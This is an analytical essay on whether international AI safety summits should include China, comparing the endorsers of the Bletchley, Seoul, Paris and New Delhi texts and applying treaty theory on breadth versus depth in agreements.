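# Breadth versus depth in AI safety forums that include China

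## What is the disagreement, and which forums is it about?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss advanced artificial intelligence and publish a joint text. Four have taken place since 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The first focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time, and on the risk that these models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control.

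China has signed some of these texts but not others, and people disagree about whether the summits should include it. One side argues that any text China can accept will be so vague that anybody could accept it. The other argues that an agreement on catastrophic risk is worth little without one of the two leading AI powers.

The two claims can both be true. Including China might weaken a text, and a stronger text might be useless without China. Much of the argument is therefore about how much China's presence weakens the wording, if at all, and how much its absence reduces safety.

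The phrase "second leading AI power" implies that the United States comes first. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes China as the main American rival in AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the University of Oxford, counts Chinese firms among the leading AI companies that have made voluntary safety commitments. The important thing for diplomacy is that Beijing can regulate those firms at home, while Washington and London cannot. How far Chinese models trail American ones is a separate, empirical question.

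### How a summit text comes about

No treaty set up the summits, and they have no fixed membership. Velasco and colleagues, writing shortly before the Paris summit, describe an improvised series of meetings, mainly for discussion, that depends heavily on the host government. They consider the informality a strength so far, because the meetings took place regularly without a formal framework. They also point out that no other forum deals specifically with the most capable AI systems, which helps explain why the dispute over China focuses on the summits.

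The host country has wide discretion over a summit's size and theme. Britain capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries, according to CSIS, while France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries and shifted the theme from safety to AI adoption. CSIS says the larger attendance made consensus much harder to reach.

Most of the drafting is not public, but official papers show how the European Union handled it for the Paris summit. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, told the member governments in November 2024 that it intended to attend the summit and endorse the resulting statements. On 2 December they authorised it to negotiate. National officials went through successive drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and could send written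 comments, and on 4 February the Commission submitted a final version that took account of them. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Italy attached a note reserving its position on one initiative, a platform for "public interest AI", because it had too few details.

The New Delhi text was also mostly written before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that went to EU delegations on 10 February 2026. It differs from the text that governments adopted nine days later in little more than spelling and grammar corrections. The draft had the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries' names. At these two summits, at least, officials had nearly finished the wording beforehand, but it was still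 open which countries would endorse it.

Consensus works slightly differently at a summit than in some international bodies, where one objection stops a decision. A government that dislikes a summit's draft statement can ask for changes and decline to sign if it does not get them. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign in Paris, and the statement went ahead without them. A reluctant government's influence therefore depends on how much the host wants its name on the statement. If the host will not publish without that name, it has to keep cutting until the government agrees, and the result may be a lowest common denominator, a text containing only what the least willing party accepts. A host that can accept an absence does not have to make those cuts. Inviting China to a summit therefore does not by itself give Beijing a veto over the text.

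None of the summit texts is legally binding. The Council of the European Union classed the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", and the governments at New Delhi described their guidelines and principles as "voluntary and non-binding" in the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) defines legal obligation as meaning that others can judge a state's behaviour under the rules and procedures of international law. The summit texts contain no procedure for ratification, no means of settling disputes and no penalties. A government that ignores one breaks no law, though it may be embarrassed at the next meeting. Press reports usually say that countries "signed" the texts, as do some official pages, but "endorsed" is more accurate because it means only that a government appears on the list of supporters.

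### Who endorsed which text

There are five texts to compare, because Seoul produced two: a declaration by leaders and, a day later, a longer statement by ministers. The list of names for Bletchley comes from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The lists for Seoul come from *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which reproduces both Seoul texts. The lists for Paris and New Delhi come from the versions of those texts on the websites of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and India's Ministry of External Affairs, respectively.

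| Text | Date | Endorsers | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
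| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other counts exist, mostly because governments can join late. During the Paris summit, the French presidency said more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). CSIS puts the total at 61, while the Canadian list has 60 entries. The New Delhi figure rose for some time. India first announced 88 endorsers, which the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU.

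China endorsed three of the five texts, and the United States and the United Kingdom each endorsed four. All three countries appear together only on the Bletchley and New Delhi lists. The 2026 New Delhi list also includes Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, which makes it much broader than the ten-country Seoul Declaration. The Seoul Declaration is the closest the series has come to a like-minded group, a forum limited to allies or democracies.

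The most useful comparison for testing China's effect is between Bletchley and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Twenty-five countries are on both original lists. Brazil, China and Ireland dropped out after Bletchley, and Mexico and New Zealand joined at Seoul. The comparison is still rough, because the host, the agenda and the state of the technology also changed in the six months between them, and each could have contributed to any difference in wording. Paris is even harder to interpret, because China signed, the United States and the United Kingdom did not, and the hosts had deliberately changed the subject.

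### Breadth, depth and specificity

Breadth is how many states, and which ones, take part in a forum or endorse its text. Which states they are matters more to this dispute than how many there are. About twice as many countries endorsed the Paris statement as the Bletchley Declaration, but the United States, the leading AI power, did not, so people worried about frontier models would not call the larger number a straightforward gain.

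Specificity is how exactly the wording sets out who will do what, about which risk and by when. It is close to what Abbott and colleagues call precision, which means that rules leave no doubt about the conduct they require, allow or forbid. They treat precision and legal obligation as separate scales. Their examples include the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on European security that was explicitly non-binding but fairly precise. They also cite the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which was binding although most of its commitments were worded in general terms. So the fact that the AI summits are voluntary cannot explain vague wording on its own.

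Depth is how far an agreement makes states act differently from how they would have acted without it. The idea comes from a much-cited article on treaties, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). Their ideal measure is the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation in a policy area that an agreement captures. Since nobody can calculate those benefits, they instead use the gap between what a treaty requires and what its members would have done anyway. For a tariff treaty, that is the required cut relative to the tariff level that would have existed without the treaty. They use what the treaty requires, rather than the change that eventually follows, because compliance is judged against the requirement. A summit text imposes no legal requirement, so a summit's depth has to be judged by what governments did afterward.

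Readers can judge how specific an agreement is from its text, but its depth depends on what the parties would have done without it. The arms control agreements of the 1970s were highly specific, with numerical limits on named weapons, but they were shallow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. Downs and colleagues observe that the Americans were building none at the time and that the Soviets could finish the ones they had started. SALT II did require real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, much as both sides had planned.

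People can also disagree about how deep a particular agreement is. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is precise and binding. Velasco and colleagues cite it as a success and attribute that partly to its clear scope. Downs and colleagues, writing less than a decade after its adoption, rated it shallow because research had found that it mostly required cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Emissions did fall, but the disagreement is about how much they would have fallen without the treaty.

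Good compliance does not settle such arguments either. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsal time by 75 percent, finds very few, and concludes that rehearsing is a waste of money. She has missed that the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what they commit to, so if every endorser of a summit text has kept to it, that may be because the text required very little.

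Loose wording can also be followed by real changes in behaviour. Velasco and colleagues list the creation of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, among the early achievements of the summit series, though the Bletchley Declaration does not mention such institutes. The summit may have prompted governments to found them, or some might have done so anyway. Downs and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate what governments would have done without an agreement, using either the situation on the day of signature or the trend in the years before, and concede that both are crude. They are cruder still for AI, because the trend up to autumn 2023 is a poor guide to what any government would have done by 2026.

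### Five marks of specificity

Disputes over whether a text is "vague" are hard to settle, so it helps to ask the same few questions about each text.

1. Does it name catastrophic harm? A general reference to "risks" or "safety" is not enough.
2. Does it name particular dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a chemical weapon or evading human oversight?
3. Does it give a task to a named actor? "All actors have a role to play" assigns nothing to anyone. Hedges like "as appropriate" weaken a task without removing it.
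4. Does it set a date? The next summit will do, provided that some piece of work is due by then and not just another meeting.
5. Does it provide for a check on progress, such as a published review of what each party has done?

The first four follow from the definition of specificity. The fifth goes a little beyond it, since a promise can be exact without any follow-up, but without a check, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had kept the promise. The last three count only where the task, date or check concerns the safety of advanced AI. A deadline for a study of job losses would not count, even though it is specific.

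A promise to "deepen cooperation on AI safety" meets none of the five criteria. Governments could instead promise that, before the next summit, their AI safety institutes will publish a shared test of whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and that ministers will review the results at the summit. That promise would meet at least four of the criteria, but it would still be shallow if the institutes had already been planning the test.

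## What did each side argue when China was invited to Bletchley Park?

Both positions on inviting China took shape between June and November 2023, while Britain was preparing the Bletchley Park summit. There was no summit text to judge yet, so politicians and commentators could only predict what effect China's presence would have. Each position combined several claims that need different evidence.

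### From "like-minded" countries to an invitation

When Britain announced the summit in June, Downing Street said only that like-minded countries would come. Devlin (2023) reported in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* that two senior Conservative MPs objected at once. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Commons defence committee, compared AI with nuclear power and wanted "total buy-in from the start". Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to understand China's AI capabilities better and to seek common standards. In July a parliamentary committee asked Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, whether the summit would be open to all nations, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which China and Russia belong. He answered that talking to like-minded countries was a sensible first step, according to The Independent's *World ‘a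 long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says*.

By late August the government had changed its mind. *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed a report by the Japanese paper Nikkei that Britain was keen to invite China and that Japan had told Britain it would not support this. Britain confirmed the invitation on 19 September. Foreign secretary James Cleverly said Britain could not protect its public from AI risks while excluding a leading AI nation, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. The timing was awkward because news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China.

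Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed on 26 October that Beijing had accepted the invitation, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). The United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China nine days earlier, and Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) still considered a last-minute withdrawal possible. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on 1 November, and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration that day. Wu also attended on the second day, though Britain did not list him and held some sessions without China, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023).

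### The case against

The best-known attack on the invitation came from Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, in an open letter a week before the summit. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes it at length. She objected partly on moral grounds, arguing that Britain should not welcome a state that had used technology to oppress millions of people. That objection does not depend on what any summit text contains. Her other main claim was that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law".

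The risk that China would break its promises counted against the invitation only if China broke them more readily than other governments did, and if a broken promise left the others worse off than no promise at all. Critics had some evidence for the first condition. Air Street Press, the publication of a London venture capital firm, accused China of still violating market-opening commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organisation in 2001. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher who thought that China's use of AI for surveillance at home was perhaps at odds with values it endorses in international agreements.

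The second part holds when the other parties give something up in return. If American companies delayed a model because Beijing had promised that Chinese companies would do the same, a Chinese breach would put the Americans at a disadvantage. Nobody at Bletchley made that kind of sacrifice. So Truss may have been right about Beijing's reliability without showing that the invitation would do harm. In *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, an opinion piece published after the summit, Connor Horsfall wrote that her prediction "may well be true" but still backed the decision to invite Beijing.

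Air Street Press put more weight on China's conduct inside international bodies. Most of its examples come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms standards. Beijing tried to move the setting of internet standards to the ITU from bodies where companies and engineers also have a say. It also backed a former Huawei executive for the agency's top post in 2022. Huawei promoted a new internet protocol that would have let network operators inspect and block content. Air Street Press also alleged that company delegates had to take their phones into the voting booth to prove they had voted as instructed.

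These examples concern an organisation with votes, permanent posts and technical standards, all worth capturing. An AI summit has none of these, and the host government controls the drafting. Air Street Press also conceded that many of the Chinese efforts had failed because democracies united to block them, which suggests that democracies can join a forum with China and still resist it. The objection would be stronger if the summits became a standing institution.

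Another argument was that democracies should settle their own views before they let China in. Air Street Press pointed out that even experts in democratic countries could not agree whether AI governance should aim to prevent catastrophe, set ethical standards or widen access, and it thought it reckless to add "a motivated adversary with a clear philosophy" to that disagreement. According to the Nikkei report, Japan similarly thought it too early to include China in top-level talks before the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had reached some consensus. Japan had its own stake in the G7 going first, since it held the group's presidency and was leading its new Hiroshima process on AI.

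Waiting makes sense if the democracies are likely to agree soon and if China would later accept rules it had no part in writing. Japan's position holds up fairly well on the first condition, because the G7 announced a code of conduct for AI developers in the week of the summit. The second condition is doubtful, and supporters of the invitation based much of their case on that doubt.

The remaining objection, that China's participation could make the summit less productive, comes closest to the idea of a lowest common denominator. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, held a private workshop on the summit's aims before Britain had settled the guest list. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim report that one attendee opposed inviting China for this reason. They write that China's presence could increase disagreement,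 make people speak less freely on some subjects, and reduce other governments' enthusiasm for coming. They add that smaller side meetings could partly make up for this.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, wrote that with China present, the summit could no longer address governments' use of AI for domestic surveillance or any other controversial issue that concerns democracies (Bradford, 2023). Darren Jones, a Labour MP who wanted China to attend, conceded that military AI would be "off the agenda" because of tension between Washington and Beijing (UKTN, *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones*).

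Critics can show that China weakens a text on catastrophic risk only if the topics lost were catastrophic risks. Surveillance is a serious abuse of AI, but Britain had not called the summit to discuss it. The early evidence on catastrophic risk pointed against the critics' claim. Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak wanted governments to describe AI as able to cause "catastrophic harm". The declaration that China endorsed does mention catastrophic harm. This is weak evidence, since Britain had invited China a month before that report and may already have been drafting with Beijing in mind. But it does rule out the simplest version of the claim, that China refuses to endorse any mention of catastrophe.

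### The case for

Sunak defended the invitation in a speech on 26 October, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak, 2023). The words "at least trying" make this a modest claim. It requires only that the possible benefits of an attempt outweigh its drawbacks, and it would have held even if China had refused to attend. It also leaves open how far a host should compromise on wording to make the attempt succeed.

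Others gave reasons why China's agreement mattered so much. Alex Petropoulos, writing in City A.M., argued that people are only as safe as the least cautious developer allows, because anyone can copy a dangerous model cheaply across borders. Huw Roberts, a contributor to Hüsch's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, gave the example of biological weapons. If Western companies stop their models from giving out dangerous information but Chinese companies do not, a would-be attacker can use a Chinese model.

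In *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless*, Petropoulos also explained why he did not expect American chip controls to solve the problem. Smugglers were already getting around them, and developers were using chips about 2.5 times more efficiently each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 1,000 top chips in 2023 would need only 64 three years later (1,000 divided by 2.5 three times). This supports his view of chip controls but complicates his argument about China, because if training a given model takes so few chips, developers in many other countries will be able to do it too, and China's agreement will no longer be enough.

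His headline, that a summit without China would be pointless, goes further than this reasoning supports. Elon Musk made the same claim after the summit, saying of the Chinese, "If they're not participants, it's pointless", according to the South China Morning Post. The claim could only be true if every risk worth discussing depended on the least careful developer. Yet the most capable models in 2023 were American, and Henshall's article describes Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, as still behind ChatGPT. Governments that tested the American models would have reduced the danger from them whatever China did. The claim also assumes that a summit text would change how Chinese developers behave, which its supporters tended not to address. Truss's doubt about compliance is a stronger objection to this claim than to the invitation, because an endorsement that Beijing ignores makes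 nobody safer.

Petropoulos compared leaving China out with disinviting the Soviets from nuclear arms talks. Robert Trager, an Oxford governance researcher, similarly told Henshall that Washington and Moscow cooperated on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty despite being on bad terms. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was less hopeful. American diplomats had told him that China "chronically subordinates" shared problems such as climate change and space debris to its rivalry with the United States. The nuclear precedent shows that rivals can reach agreements, but those agreements may be shallow. By the measure of Downs and colleagues, the arms limits of the 1970s changed rather little.

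Several attendees at the GovAI workshop made a different argument, about timing. They thought the summit might be the only chance to include China in productive talks. The G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich market democracies, would leave China out by default, and the United Nations, which includes it, would struggle to make progress. They also thought Chinese AI policy had a "plasticity" that would not last, because Beijing would be harder to influence once it had written its own rules and taken public positions. They expected it to accept a global framework more readily if it could see itself as a co-creator.

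This argument holds only if an invitation in 2023 changed Chinese policy more than a later one could have. Two analyses from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, lend it some support. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) reports that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley and that senior officials, including Premier Li Qiang, later called for measures against the loss of human control over AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that the inclusion of prominent Chinese figures at Bletchley, along with a public statement on extinction risk signed by some Chinese scientists, "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority". However, it also traces Chinese concern about AI safety back to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. AI models also became much more capable after the summit. Bletchley probably helped to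 strengthen a trend that had already begun. As for the fear that there would be no second chance, China later endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts, though nobody can know whether it would have done so if it had been left out in 2023.

### What Beijing asked for

China set out its own aims two weeks before the summit. President Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contains eleven proposals, some of which concern safety. Beijing called for testing based on levels of risk and joint work against the misuse of AI by terrorists, and it wanted developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

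Beijing's other proposals concerned development and equal access. It argued that every country, whatever its size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI, that rich countries should help poorer ones close the gap, and that developing countries should have more say in governance. It also opposed "forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back and disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", evidently a reference to the chip controls. A statement that includes these points has less room for safety, though it could still be precise about safety.

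China's proposal to make AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms is a more direct problem. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, it cannot recall the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Governments that wanted to restrict the release of dangerous models would therefore disagree with Beijing on substance, and vague wording is one way to hide such a disagreement. The proposals on procedure could also weaken texts. They include decisions by consensus, a "gradual approach", full respect for differences between national policies, and discussion of a new governance body within the UN.

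The Initiative is vague when judged by the same standards as the summit texts. It refers to "unpredictable risks" without mentioning catastrophe, sets no deadlines and includes no way to check progress. A summit text written entirely to China's preferences would probably have covered more subjects, in looser wording, than the one Sunak wanted.

Wu's speech at Bletchley drew on both halves of the Initiative. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that had a representative at the summit, notes that he called for human control of AI and a greater voice for developing countries. Reuters quoted him as saying that countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI". Drexel interpreted that phrase as a complaint about American chip controls. He also noted that Wu had defended open release just as some in the West were turning against it.

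These aims have changed little since. Quartz (2026) reported that a senior Chinese economic official criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to technology in June 2026, and that Beijing supported a UN-led framework. A month later, Xi (2026) gave a keynote speech on a "just and equitable" system of AI governance.

### Weak wording and broken promises

Critics of the invitation often treated China's influence on a text and its willingness to comply with one as a single problem. China exerts its influence before governments adopt a text, and the wording shows it, but compliance can be judged only by what Beijing does afterwards.

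The two charges are also in tension. A government that intends to ignore an agreement has little reason to fight over its wording, because strong language wouldn't constrain it. If Chinese diplomats bargain hard to remove a clause, they presumably expect it to cause them problems, perhaps because other governments could point to a breach. Someone could consistently hold both views, for example by arguing that Beijing removes the promises outsiders could check and then ignores the rest. But that claim is more specific than what Truss or Air Street Press argued, and it needs evidence about particular clauses.

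The two problems also have different remedies. If China weakens the wording, the host can exclude China or stop making concessions for its signature. Excluding China doesn't address non-compliance, because a country outside an agreement has promised nothing. Non-compliance requires a way to check what every party does.

Jones pointed to one way distrust of China can weaken an agreement even if Chinese diplomats never ask for a change. He thought the Americans would not accept a regulator with power over their companies, "especially when they fear that China will just do what it wants anyway". In that case, the United States would water down the agreement. Excluding China from the summit would not help, since American companies would face the same Chinese competitors either way.

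On the summit's last day, Sunak recalled in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said there could never be an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. China's endorsement refuted the second group but not the first, because most of the first group had never doubted that Beijing would endorse a text, only what that text would be worth.

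## Does adding members make an agreement weaker?

Political scientists and economists debated breadth and depth for decades, mostly in work on fisheries, pollution and trade, before anyone applied the problem to AI. In their theories, a reluctant member can lead the others to agree to less, and a demanding agreement can deter reluctant states from joining. Either mechanism can force a choice between broad, shallow agreements and narrow, deep ones, but only the first gives a reason to exclude a state that wants to join.

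### The least enthusiastic party

The first mechanism is best known as the law of the least ambitious program, a name the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal gave it in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace it to three assumptions: a decision usually needs the consent of every state it will apply to, governments choose by weighing the consequences they expect, and each government cares only about its own gains and losses.

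If every government must consent to a rule, and each will accept it only up to some level of strictness, the least willing government sets the limit. Underdal concluded that joint action would be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". A new member lowers that limit if it is more reluctant than every existing member, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

If an agreement can only be as strong as its most reluctant member will accept, adding fifty governments doesn't weaken it as long as none is more reluctant than that member. Large groups tend to reach weaker agreements only because they are more likely to include a reluctant government. Critics who want to exclude China therefore have to show that it is more reluctant about the wording in question than every other participating government, which may be true of some clauses but not others.

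In 1998 Underdal narrowed the law, arguing that only "pivotal" parties, meaning those the agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which took effect although the United States had rejected it. The Paris AI statement likewise went ahead without the United States and the United Kingdom. But the larger a state's share of the problem, the harder it is to do without, so in AI the country whose participation is worth most is also the one best placed to weaken the text.

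Consensus can also work against the reluctant party. Hovi and Sprinz point out that if a rule stays in force until the members agree to change it, the keenest member can block any attempt to weaken it. Their example is the UN Security Council's economic sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Any permanent member could have vetoed the sanctions at the start, but once they were in force, it took only one permanent member to prevent their removal. The AI summits lack this protection because each host starts a new text, so a government that dislikes a phrase from an earlier summit only has to keep it out of the next statement.

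### Starting with a small group

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom asked in 1996 whether good compliance with treaties meant much. In 1998 they based advice on this kind of reasoning, arguing that a large organisation will tend to become deeper if it starts small than if it starts with many members.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their model with eleven states ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. The members vote on a single level of cuts for the whole group, and the middle member's preferred level wins. If all eleven join, the group adopts the sixth state's preferred level, but if only the five keenest join, it adopts the third state's, which is much stricter. The five can then admit others once they will accept something close to that level, so that growth does not undo what the founders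 agreed. Gilligan mentions a similar and common account of European integration, in which the European Community began with six states partly because others did not want to integrate as far.

A group that admits states in sequence gets no cooperation from the excluded ones while it waits for them to join. That may be tolerable for a customs union, but it is harder to accept if one of the excluded states could cause a catastrophe in the meantime.

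A single reluctant newcomer also weakens an agreement less under voting than under consensus, because it barely shifts the middle of the group. But Gilligan notes that a state that loses an international vote can refuse to sign, whereas an electoral district that loses a vote in a legislature still has to obey the law. Switching from consensus to majority voting would therefore let a summit adopt stronger language without making a reluctant state do anything more.

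### Why demanding agreements lose members

The second mechanism arises because no authority can force a state to join a treaty or comply with it. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, so that every member does better by staying in and complying than by leaving or cheating. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models such treaties in two ways. In the first model, the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on each other. In the second, countries deal with each other repeatedly, and the agreement has to survive any attempt to renegotiate it. Barrett concluded from both models that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

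Countries can free ride on a climate treaty. A stable climate benefits those that cut nothing as well as those that cut a lot, so the more a treaty's members do, the more attractive it is to stay outside. Members could threaten to abandon their own cuts if anyone left, but if those cuts are very valuable to them, a country thinking of leaving has little reason to believe the threat. Members would carry out only mild threats, and these can keep a country in the treaty only if the sacrifice it requires is small. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* sums up Barrett's prediction that either many signatories promise very little or a few promise a lot.

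Shallow agreements may still be the better choice. In later work on consensus treaties, Barrett slightly relaxed the usual assumption about rationality and found that countries will often do better with a treaty that everybody joins, even though it has to require less of each member. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models agreements over time and finds that narrow, deep agreements outlast broad, shallow ones, which are short-lived.

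Free riding is much less tempting in a weakest-link problem, where everyone's safety depends on whichever party takes the least care. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* distinguishes these problems from those that depend on the combined effort of all states and those that one or a few states can solve for everyone. The standard example of a weakest-link problem is disease eradication, because an infection that survives in one country can spread back to the rest. A country that neglects the work endangers itself too. But Barrett (2003) found that coordination is not always enough, even when the worldwide benefits of eradication exceed the costs, and that eradication generally needs strong international institutions.

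In a weakest-link problem, where the outcome depends on the least careful state, a strict agreement among states that are already careful adds less protection than bringing in the others. Smallpox eradication was a problem of this kind. Some countries could not eliminate the disease by themselves, so success depended on others paying for the work. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) recounts that the money was hard to raise, although the benefits were more than 400 times the costs. Once rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home, they gained more from a dollar spent on the countries that still had it than from another dollar spent on their own hospitals.

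### Five states and one reluctant power

The effect of adding members depends heavily on the type of problem, as an invented example shows. Five states are negotiating how strictly to regulate their AI developers, on a scale from 0 to 10. States A, B, C and D would accept levels up to 8, 7, 6 and 5 respectively, and each has 15 percent of the world's frontier AI capability. State E would accept only 2, and it has the remaining 40 percent. Every state keeps its promises, and a state outside the agreement does not regulate its developers.

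If all five must agree on one level, they settle on 2. If the other four leave E out, they settle on 5, the most that D will accept. There are two simple ways to measure the resulting safety. One averages the states' levels, weighted by their shares of capability, which suits a danger that grows with the amount of unregulated development. The other takes the lowest level anywhere, which suits a weakest-link problem.

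| Arrangement | Levels | Safety if it adds up by share | Safety if the lowest level decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, one level | 2 for everyone | 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 | 2 |
| Four without E, one level | 5 for A to D, 0 for E | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | 0 |
| All five, each at its own level | 8, 7, 6, 5 and 2 | 3.9 + 0.8 = 4.7 | 2 |

If safety adds up by share, leaving E out gives the better result, 3.0 against 2.0. If overall safety depends on the lowest level, including E is better, because a strict agreement among the other four does not protect anyone from E. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about how China negotiates and still disagree about inviting it, because they are worried about different dangers.

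The first result also depends on how reluctant the state is and how much capability it holds. Exclusion gives the higher sum when M × (1 − s) is greater than L, where L is the level the reluctant state accepts, M is the level the others would agree on without it, and s is its share of capability. With M at 5 and s at 0.4, the left side is 3, so E would be worth including if it accepted any level above 3. If it accepted only level 2, it would be worth including if it held more than 60 percent of capability.

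The most questionable assumption is that E does nothing when it is outside. If E would regulate at level 2 anyway, excluding it gives a sum of 3.8 and a lowest level of 2. Bringing it in at level 2 then gains nothing on either measure, and E's promise would be shallow. The value of China's signature therefore depends on what Beijing would do without signing.

The argument against including E is also open to doubt. A, B, C and D could sign a joint text at level 2 and still regulate more strictly at home, or sign a second agreement among themselves at level 5. If they did, the sum would be 3.8 with E inside the wider group. Including E therefore does harm only if the weak joint text replaces a stronger one that the others would have agreed on. This could easily happen, because ministers have limited time and a published statement can make the issue look settled, but that is a claim about politics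 and can't be derived from the arithmetic.

### Does everyone have to accept the same obligation?

In the last row of the table, each state takes on the most it would accept. The sum, 4.7, is higher than in either of the other arrangements, and the lowest level is the same as when all five share one obligation, so breadth and depth no longer conflict. Gilligan argued that this holds for a large class of agreements, and that the trade-off comes from assuming that all members must set their policies at the same level.

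He imagines three states that share a body of water. Two are committed to cleaning it up and the third is not. If the first two can agree on low pollution limits, he sees no reason why they should relax those limits when the third joins. The third state objects to a strict limit on its own pollution, but it does not want its neighbours to pollute more. An agreement with two strict limits and one looser limit leaves all three better off, provided the looser limit is below what the third state used to emit.

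His formal model even suggests that the keen states will do more when the reluctant one joins. Each of five states wants to emit some pollution itself and wants the others to emit none. If left alone, four would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One state, chosen at random, proposes a treaty that lists the members and a limit for each. If any invited state refuses, bargaining moves to another round and no state cuts emissions in the meantime.

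In the treaty among all five, the fifth state cuts its pollution from 2 to 1.34 and the other four reduce theirs to about 0.84 together, so the total falls to 2.18. If the four could commit to leaving the fifth out, they would emit about 1.47 together and the fifth would stay at 2, for a total of 3.47. The four cut less in the smaller treaty because they get less in return. A new member's cuts benefit the others, so the state writing the proposal can ask them for further cuts in exchange.

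The model assumes away much of the problem that worried Barrett. Gilligan's fifth state would prefer to stay outside and benefit from the other four's cuts. It joins because, in the model, its refusal would stop the treaty from taking effect. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation, since real treaties do not usually wait for every relevant state to ratify.

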